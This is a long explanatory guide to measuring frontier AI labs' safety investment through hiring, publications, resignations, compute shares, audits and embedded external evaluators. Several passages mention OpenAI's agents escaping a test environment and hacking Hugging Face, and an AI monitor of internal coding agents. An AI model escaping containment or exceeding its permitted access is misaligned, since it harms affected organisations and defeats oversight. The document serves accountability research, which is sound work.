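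Companies that keep their staff numbers private still advertise vacancies. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, analysed vacancies at leading AI developers in early March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. The share for sales and related jobs had risen over the previous year from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI.

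These figures suggest that much of both companies' recruitment was for selling products, but the analysis doesn't separate safety research from other research. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that job postings describe the jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff. A team with 20 vacancies could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet, and one advertisement could lead to ten hires or none. A company that advertises ten safety jobs because ten people have resigned is only trying to replace them.

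Searching postings for the word "safety" can also turn up communications jobs. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reports that in August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI was advertising jobs that involved explaining its safety work to the public, including one for a "strategic narrative and impact lead". Clear explanations of safety work can be useful, but a researcher who counted this job as safety research would be treating hiring someone to make claims as evidence that the claims are true. OpenAI later took the advertisement down, so researchers need dated copies of postings, as they do of pledges.

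### Counting safety publications

Another substitute is the share of a company's published research that concerns safety. In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The study rounded each safety probability to a yes or no, then estimated how each company's safety share had changed over time.

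The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The fall was surprising because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. But the author points out that Anthropic may have started to publish more about its products, which would lower the share without any drop in safety work.

The companies also publish different things. A paper in an index isn't equivalent to a post on a company's blog, and OpenAI seems choosier than Anthropic about what it posts. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post could change a typical year's safety share by about 17 percentage points. The cross-posted version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* includes an author's note that the count is accurate but its connection to the real question is doubtful.

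A company can also do safety research without publishing it. The author knows safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seem to have more trouble getting permission to publish. Publications are therefore better evidence of what a company is willing to release than of how its researchers spend their time.

### What does a resignation show?

Departures attract more attention than staff totals, partly because people who leave sometimes explain why. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most economically valuable work), and that only about 16 were left by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but did not give another number.

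Kokotajlo knew many of the people involved, which makes his estimate more informative than a search of online profiles. But he left in April, and the figures don't show how many new people OpenAI hired. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects.

To judge whether departures are unusual, researchers need a rate for safety staff and the same rate for everyone else:

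departure rate = people who left during the year / average number of staff

If 8 of a company's 50 safety researchers leave in a year, their departure rate is 16 per cent. If 64 of its other 400 researchers also leave, the rate is the same for both groups, and the safety departures may reflect only a competitive job market. If only 20 of the others leave, their rate is 5 per cent, and the higher rate among safety researchers needs an explanation specific to safety work.

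A count of safety departures also misses protests by other staff. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, so most safety headcounts would not have included him. Yet he left because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

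People leave for different reasons. City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?* reports that Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans to put ads in ChatGPT, and notes that people who leave don't always give ethics as the only reason. Departures also include dismissals. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson resigned.

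Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, and he said that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough. His account matters more than the loss of one employee, because he knew how OpenAI prepared the documents that outsiders rely on. Researchers can use such testimony to decide what to check, such as whether a published safety report matches the tests behind it. The testimony isn't proof on its own, since people who leave in protest are probably not typical of the staff.

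### When a company dissolves a safety team

OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. In February 2026 it dissolved its Mission Alignment team, formed in 2024 to keep its models safe and in line with human values. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation" and reassigned six or seven people, but did not reveal where they went. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, but he had left the company by August, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

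In July OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain took over as interim head. OpenAI's survey answer to the Future of Life Institute, which named Heidecke as one of the company's two safety leaders, was out of date within weeks.

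The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this report, then added the company's denial that "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain, but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

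Both accounts describe senior staff responsible for separate risks, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. The accounts differ on whether this arrangement is still a team. A headcount would probably have been the same before and after, so it couldn't show whether the work suffered.

A reorganisation can help if it puts safety specialists closer to the people who build the models. But it can also leave nobody with an overall view of the risks, and a manager responsible for both research and safety may put research first when a deadline approaches. Safety staff on mixed teams can also drift into other work. Suppose a company splits a ten-person testing team among three product groups. A year later, four still test full time and six spend half their time on product features. The company still employs all ten, but testing now gets the equivalent of seven full-time staff.

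OpenAI also dissolves teams outside safety. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the company folded its robotics staff into larger groups and said the change would speed up progress. Dissolving a team is therefore not in itself a sign that OpenAI has turned against safety. But the company was also under pressure to rein in spending, so the comparison doesn't show that such changes are harmless.

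Researchers should record a dissolved team as a change in structure and treat its effect on the work as unknown until they have better evidence. They could check after six and twelve months whether the same people still do the same work, whether reports on new models still include the same tests, and who can delay a release. OpenAI mentioned Preparedness in its 2026 survey answer, so researchers can compare that answer with its next one.

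### Does headcount matter if AI does the research?

AI systems now do some safety work. OpenAI's survey answer includes a project called "Automating Alignment". It also describes a system in which an AI model reviews what the company's internal coding agents do and raises an alert if they seem to act against a user's intentions. OpenAI says the system covers all standard uses of these agents. Reviewing that much material by hand would take a far larger staff.

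Headcount is a weaker measure of how much safety work a company does when AI agents do some of its research. Suppose a developer has 400 researchers, of whom 50 work on safety, and its agents do as much work as another 1,000 researchers. If the agents do 20 researchers' worth of safety work, safety's share of all research is 70 out of 1,400, or 5 per cent. If they do 300 researchers' worth, the share is 25 per cent. Safety staff make up 12.5 per cent of the company's researchers in both cases.

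People still have to choose the questions and check the answers, especially when the agents doing the research may have the faults under study. To judge whether there are enough people to do this, researchers would need to know how much work each person reviews. If 50 people check 500 agent reports a month, each has 10 to read. If the agents start producing 5,000, each person has 100, and must either spend less time on each report or leave some unread.

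## What can the computing power and money given to safety show?

AI agents and most experiments on AI models run on specialised chips, and a chip running a safety experiment can't help train the company's next product at the same time. How a developer divides its computing power (compute) is therefore evidence of its priorities, and it also reflects the use of AI agents, which a staff count leaves out. The usual measure, the safety compute share, is the computing power used for safety work divided by a stated total. OpenAI made the best-known promise about this share in 2023, but its wording left the total unclear.

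### A fifth of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) first says the company is dedicating 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" to the effort, and later describes the commitment as "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

Read literally, "to date" ties the promise to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A headline in the South China Morning Post left those words out and described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The two readings soon diverge if the company keeps buying chips. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise, and its fleet then doubles every year:

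| | Fleet | Share if safety keeps 20 units | Units needed for 20% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the promise | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| One year later | 200 | 10% | 40 |
| Two years later | 400 | 5% | 80 |
| Three years later | 800 | 2.5% | 160 |

A developer that set aside 20 units throughout would keep the literal promise, but safety's share would fall to 2.5 per cent after three years. To keep the broader promise, it would need to give safety 160 units by then.

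"Secured" is also unclear. It may include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, in which case nobody could have used a fifth of them at the start. OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute" and did not promise the whole amount to one team, so computing power other staff used to study the same problem would presumably count.

### What the team received

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Within days, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from the company's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets.

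The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Jan Leike's public statement after resigning supports their account. He had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, and wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied to Leike in public. They thanked him and promised rigorous testing of new models. The passages Kahn quotes don't mention the 20 per cent.

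A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share of computing power at only about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The summary doesn't specify the total behind the percentage or include a reply from OpenAI.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how much computing power it promised for each year. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In the invented fleet, the team would get 20 units a year, 5 units a year, or 1 or 2 units a year and then a large final allocation. If the team received 1 to 2 per cent of the fleet as it grew from 100 to 200 units in the first year, it had between 1 and 4 units, which is consistent only with the third reading.

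It is hard to believe that OpenAI was going to deliver the compute later, because it dissolved the Superalignment team three years before the compute would have been due. Later delivery is still possible, since the pledge allowed for work by other teams and its four years run until July 2027. A tracker should therefore record that good evidence contradicts the promise for the Superalignment team, and that the company's total is unknown. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much it has since used to study the alignment of superintelligence.

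OpenAI set no rule to go with its pledge. It could have written one in a sentence, for example by promising to give the team a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter and to publish the amount used.

### Anthropic's one-week measurement

In September 2026 Anthropic reported how much computing power it had used for safety work, rather than promising an amount. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the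 week as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, evaluations, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of safety work.

This total covers only research and development, so it excludes the chips used to answer customers' questions. If a developer uses half its computing power for research and development, 6 per cent of that half is 3 per cent of everything. OpenAI pledged a share of all the compute it had secured, so the two percentages can't show that Anthropic gives safety less than a third of what OpenAI promised.

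Press accounts also conflict over a second figure, 12 per cent:

| Account | What the 12 per cent describes |
|---|---|
| Soni, Infobae and Business Today | Safety's share of the compute used for research carried out by AI |
| Ghaffary | The top of a range for "safety monitoring", which varies with the type of research |
| EconoTimes | AI-driven research's share of all research compute |

The first interpretation is the most likely. Soni, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all agree on it. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, in Bloomberg, reports a range of 6 to 12 per cent, which is also compatible with this interpretation. But Ghaffary describes the range as a share of Anthropic's computing resources, without limiting the total to research, and "monitoring" is narrower than the safety research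 that Infobae lists. None of the other sources shares the interpretation in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

If the first interpretation is right, safety's share of the remaining research compute must have been below 6 per cent. For example, if the research carried out by AI used a quarter of the compute, safety work would have taken 3 per cent of the total in that quarter and another 3 per cent in the rest. Its share would then have been 12 per cent of the compute used by AI and 4 per cent of the remainder, so Anthropic's agents would be devoting a larger share of their compute to safety than the rest of the company.

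### Why one week isn't enough

Training a large model can use a great deal of computing power for weeks and then stop. Safety's share can therefore change sharply even if the safety researchers do exactly the same work:

| Week | Research compute | Safety compute | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 1,000 units | 60 units | 6% |
| Large training run | 2,000 units | 60 units | 3% |
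| Training paused | 500 units | 60 units | 12% |

The last row describes a real possibility. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models hacked Hugging Face's systems. Such a pause may be a costly and substantive response to safety concerns, but the share would make it look as if the company had doubled its safety research. Developers should publish the amounts as well as the percentage, preferably for each week.

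A company that reports a single week could also choose a flattering one. Anthropic's figure is so low that this seems unlikely, but the company did choose the week, the categories and the method. It has also given no earlier figure for comparison. Soni reports that Anthropic will publish its measures regularly. Later figures will be more useful than the first if the company keeps its definitions the same.

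A low share doesn't by itself show neglect. According to Business Today, Anthropic points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A researcher who spends a month reading records of an agent's behaviour may need very few chips, while a team training a new model may need tens of thousands. The share is more useful for tracking one company over time than for judging whether 6 per cent is enough.

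### How an audit of computing power would work

Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators who could check figures like these, but somebody still has to decide what they should check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a method. They want to verify that a company has slowed its development of more capable models by moving computing power to other uses. Their scheme has four steps:

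1. **The company logs every job.** Each entry records how many hours the job ran on which type of chip, when it ran and who started it. Entries for research jobs also identify the code and data, and link to any agents or further jobs that the job started. For jobs in which a model answers a customer, the log records whether the answers later feed into training.
2. **The company sorts and adds up the jobs.** AI systems and people classify each job as capabilities work or something else. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its fleet sat idle.
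3. **The company publishes the shares.** It might do so every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion rates for chips, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve.
4. **An outside auditor checks the report.**

Chip counts need converting into computing power because a new chip may do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. Suppose a safety team gets 20 old chips out of a company's 100, and the other 80 are each four times as fast. The team has 20 per cent of the chips but only 20 / (20 + 320), or 5.9 per cent, of the computing power. If the New Yorker is right that the Superalignment team had OpenAI's oldest hardware, a count of chips would have exaggerated the team's share of computing power.

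Dean and Larsen give an invented breakdown of what a company might publish:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Even with this much detail, the safety share is open to argument. If all the "other research" concerns safety, the share is 4 per cent of the whole fleet, or 5.9 per cent of research. Counting the misuse filters as safety work raises it to 8 per cent of the fleet. But "other research" means research that does little to make models more capable, so it could include work on the economy or on cheaper cooling. Campaigners who want to know the safety share would need separate figures for safety research and the rest of this category.

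### How wrong could the published shares be?

Staff may make honest mistakes, such as misunderstanding a category or using a poor conversion rate between chips. If a published number becomes a target, managers might also give a borderline project the more flattering label, or move work onto outside computers that the log doesn't cover, without telling an obvious lie. Dean and Larsen also consider deliberate deception by executives, and by employees acting without their leaders' knowledge.

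They argue that the basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give a company strong reasons to cheat. They claim that additional measures could keep an audit's error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This estimate comes from reasoning about possible attacks, so it needs testing at a real company, preferably by people who try to hide work from the auditor.

An error of 6 percentage points would be small enough to detect the slowdown in Dean and Larsen's illustration, which cuts capabilities work from 66 to 20 per cent of all compute, but too large to measure safety research. If safety research is measured at 4 per cent, the true figure could be anything from zero to 10. Even if they mean 6 per cent of the capabilities figure, the error would be about 4 points, as much as the whole share for other research.

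The scheme would help more directly by having the company describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category was really used for capabilities work, 30 independent draws would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2 per cent was misclassified, the chance would be about 45 per cent. Somebody would also have to recognise the mistake from the company's own description.

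### When research makes models both safer and more capable

Much AI research advances both safety and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI lists it among the current techniques for aligning AI, but it also makes chatbots more useful to paying customers. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as able as a person, to work on alignment. Such a system could probably help to build more powerful models too.

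Companies and auditors need a rule for such work. According to Soni, Anthropic counted computing power that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and called its figures conservative for this reason. Dean and Larsen are stricter, since they count anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Suppose a developer divides 100 units of research compute like this:

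| Purpose of the research | Units |
|---|---|
| Safety only | 3 |
| Mainly safety, with some gain in capability | 3 |
| Both equally | 4 |
| Mainly capability, with some gain in safety | 10 |
| Capability only | 80 |

Dean and Larsen's rule gives a safety share of 3 per cent. Anthropic's rule gives 6 per cent, assuming it counts research done mainly for safety. A developer that counted every project with some safety benefit would report 20 per cent.

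The strict rule is suitable for judging whether a company is slowing down, because work that makes a model more powerful does so even if it also improves safety. But it would be unfair to treat 3 per cent as the developer's whole safety effort, because a method that makes models more honest protects users even if it also helps sell the product.

The same problem arises outside AI. If the clothing company pays for wider factory doors, workers can escape more easily and lorries load faster. The doors protect the workers whatever the reason for installing them, but they are weaker evidence that the campaign changed the company's priorities, because faster loading alone might have justified the cost.

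Research that only improves safety is better evidence of a company's priorities because the company gives up more to do it. Developers could publish separate figures for research that mainly serves safety, research that mainly serves capability and research that serves both equally. Readers could then see how much the safety share depends on counting research that serves both. It would also be easier to catch a company that moved projects into the safety category after a campaign if it had to publish the old classification alongside the new one for at least one reporting period.

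### What does Anthropic's prospectus add?

Spending is a useful supplement because it measures staff and computing power in the same unit. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $4 billion on research compute. If safety gets 15 per cent of the first and 6 per cent of the second, it receives $150 million plus $240 million. That is 7.8 per cent of the research budget, a figure that neither the headcount nor the compute share gives on its own.

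Private companies rarely publish enough to do this calculation, but a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose much more. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the same period of 2025. Revenue grew even faster, so these costs fell from 201 to 55 per cent of revenue.

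The $8.95 billion is a single total, so it can't show how much Anthropic spent on safety. US accounting rules require companies to disclose research and development costs but have no category for AI safety. The 6 per cent figure applies only to research, and only to one week in July, after the half-year had ended, so multiplying the total by 6 per cent to get $537 million would not give a reliable figure for safety compute. If research took half of the computing bill and the July share was typical, safety compute would have cost about $270 million, but either assumption could be badly wrong.

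The prospectus also lists what Anthropic has agreed to spend. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), the company has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion under terms that extend into 2029. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts all of Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. The New York Times puts the total at up to $807 billion, but The Indian Express notes that some of the agreements are conditional and the final cost could be lower. Anthropic can later use the capacity it has committed to buy for customers, training or safety research.

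Hindustan Times also reports a $200 million commitment to work with governments to study how AI affects economies and society. This addresses some critics' worries about jobs, but not others' worries that AI will escape human control.

### Would a financial filing be more reliable?

Executives and companies can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors, which gives them a reason to check their numbers. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to report how they divide their computing power where misreporting brings a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with stronger penalties.

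The move would matter because California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, $1 million pays for about half an hour of computing and infrastructure.

A company has reason to make its safety effort sound large in a press release aimed at campaigners, but it may prefer to make the cost sound small in a prospectus written for investors. thezvi argues that Anthropic's filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay real costs to avoid them. If the same safety figure appeared in both kinds of document, a researcher would have more reason to believe it, because the company would have had opposite reasons to distort it.

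Some of the largest costs of safety may never appear as safety spending. According to The Indian Express, the prospectus reveals that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If the delay made a product three months late, the company could lose far more in sales than it spends on safety research, but its accounts would show only lower revenue. To estimate that cost, researchers would need the planned and actual dates of the training run, the company's reasons at the time, and some evidence that it had the chips to begin on schedule. Without evidence about the chips, a company that was waiting for them could claim it had delayed out of caution.

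## What can access for outside testers and auditors show?

Only the developer knows how many safety researchers it employs or how it divides its chips. When it lets outsiders test a model, the testers also know what happened, and they can publish their own account. If a developer announces that independent experts spent a month testing its new model, and the experts report that they had access for three days, a researcher can spot the contradiction without seeing anything inside the company.

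Granting access is a substantive response if critics had demanded outside scrutiny, but it isn't evidence that a model is safe. The terms of access affect what an evaluator can discover, so researchers should code those terms before they read the findings.

### What does "externally tested" mean?

The phrase could describe an afternoon with a finished chatbot or several months with a company's training records. Eight questions separate the possibilities. (A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training.)

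| Question for the coder | Weak access | Strong access |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the testers? | The developer | Someone else |
| Do they depend on the developer for money? | They take fees or own shares | They take neither |
| Which version did they test? | The final one only | The final one and earlier checkpoints |
| How long did they have? | A few days | Months, or continuous access |
| When did they start? | After staff were using the model widely | Before staff used it widely |
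| What could they see? | The model's answers | Training records, incident reports and staff |
| Who decides what they publish? | The developer | The testers, who can also disclose redactions |
| Could a bad result delay the release? | No rule | A named body must deal with it first |

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) examine similar design questions in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising concerns.

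The coder should also record whether each answer comes from the developer, the evaluator or both. The Future of Life Institute's index separates running new tests from reviewing the developer's own tests. This distinction helps because a reviewer can find a mistake in the developer's argument but may never use the model.

A clean result means less when the evaluator has seen fewer records. Suppose a model acts against its user's wishes in one of every 1,000 tasks. An evaluator who reads the records of 500 randomly chosen tasks has a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Reading 3,000 raises the chance to 95 per cent. If the developer picks the records, neither figure applies, because the developer could leave out the bad ones.

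### Tested before release, but already in use

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said outside testers of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The organisations it had worked with included the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

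For a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a coder can confirm from the evaluators' own pages who tested the model and which versions Apollo Research saw. METR published a summary of its "predeployment evaluation" on 26 June 2026. Apollo lists an assessment dated 9 July that covered deception and sabotage and compared the model with pre-release checkpoints. But the word "predeployment" does not show whether OpenAI's own staff were already using the model.

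Suppose a developer's staff start using a new model on 10 March. Outside testers receive it on 1 April and finish on 21 April, and the public gets it on 1 May. The developer can truthfully say that outsiders tested the model before release, but staff had already been using it for six weeks when that testing ended, perhaps to write code and run experiments on the company's own systems.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model inside the company. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator (one that works inside the developer), so it had an interest in this conclusion.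 The argument about timing is still sound, because testing the final version can't prevent an accident that happens earlier in development.

In 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked companies six questions about external testing before release and three about their internal use of models. OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment in the institute's index, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. Yet the institute advised it to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff use a model broadly, "rather than after". A yes-or-no question about external testing would not have revealed this weakness.

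### What did Anthropic and OpenAI promise?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer host outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which promises a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

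This wording is specific enough for a matching rule. Someone tracking the response can check whether the access continues over time, whether it resembles an employee's, and whether the evaluators assess the company against its own safety rules.

About a month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive this access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

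Anthropic gives some outside evaluators much less access than others. Reuters describes three tiers, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Researchers should therefore code each evaluator's access separately instead of giving Anthropic one score.

In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have published their terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further details. The terms differ considerably from METR's at Anthropic:

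| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Began by October 2026 | Four months, six people | Six weeks from early December |
| **What they may see** | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
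| **What they may publish** | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | Two reports, with redactions whose effect Apollo can explain | A report on released models only, with redactions whose effect Transluce can explain |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest to date using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. Its work may make the models safer, but a coder should record it mainly as help with research.

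### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This statement is the best evidence that the first phase falls short of Altman's pledge, because Transluce negotiated the terms and has little reason to play down its own project.

thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the first job the pledge describes. The evaluators also can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, according to the researcher Sydney Von Arx in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they discuss anything substantial. An employee who wants to report a problem that managers are hiding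 might well stay silent.

Some of the strongest criticism comes from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Fired employees may judge their former employer harshly, but the published terms support the complaint that access is limited.

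OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of the material assessors can receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. The list includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, from which testers can learn far more than from questioning a finished model.

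A tracker could fairly record that OpenAI has expanded outside access but has not yet provided what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, after the pilot, and the tracker can use the same questions then to see whether the terms have improved. Anthropic comes much closer on access, despite the exclusions. Only the reports METR publishes will show whether it really checks Anthropic against its safety commitments.

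### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR began a separate study at Anthropic before the pledge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

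That is about 28 weeks of one person's work. By comparison, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. Even if all three attended every day, that is 18 days of one person's work, or less than four working weeks. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the investigators also give these details in their own account of their limits.

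At Anthropic, METR estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

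Better access did not make every kind of evidence reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR had earlier criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. An evaluator inside the company can collect more of these opinions, but they may still be inaccurate.

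### What if the company redacts the evidence?

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had affected important evidence. It also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

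Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what was driving the speedup would harm Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster. The second reason is plausible for this study, because its most useful evidence could also show other developers how to speed up their research. It would be much less convincing for a report on whether staff had ignored a safety rule.

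A second evaluator could examine the same evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusion. This would show how much the result depends on METR's judgement, much as a second coder does for press releases, though the evidence would still not be public.

Redaction rights can also affect which subjects evaluators cover. Before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets. OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

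Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the lack of such results in the public report isn't evidence that Transluce found no problems with those models. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a serious problem could still reach people with influence over the company.

### Can evaluators criticise their hosts?

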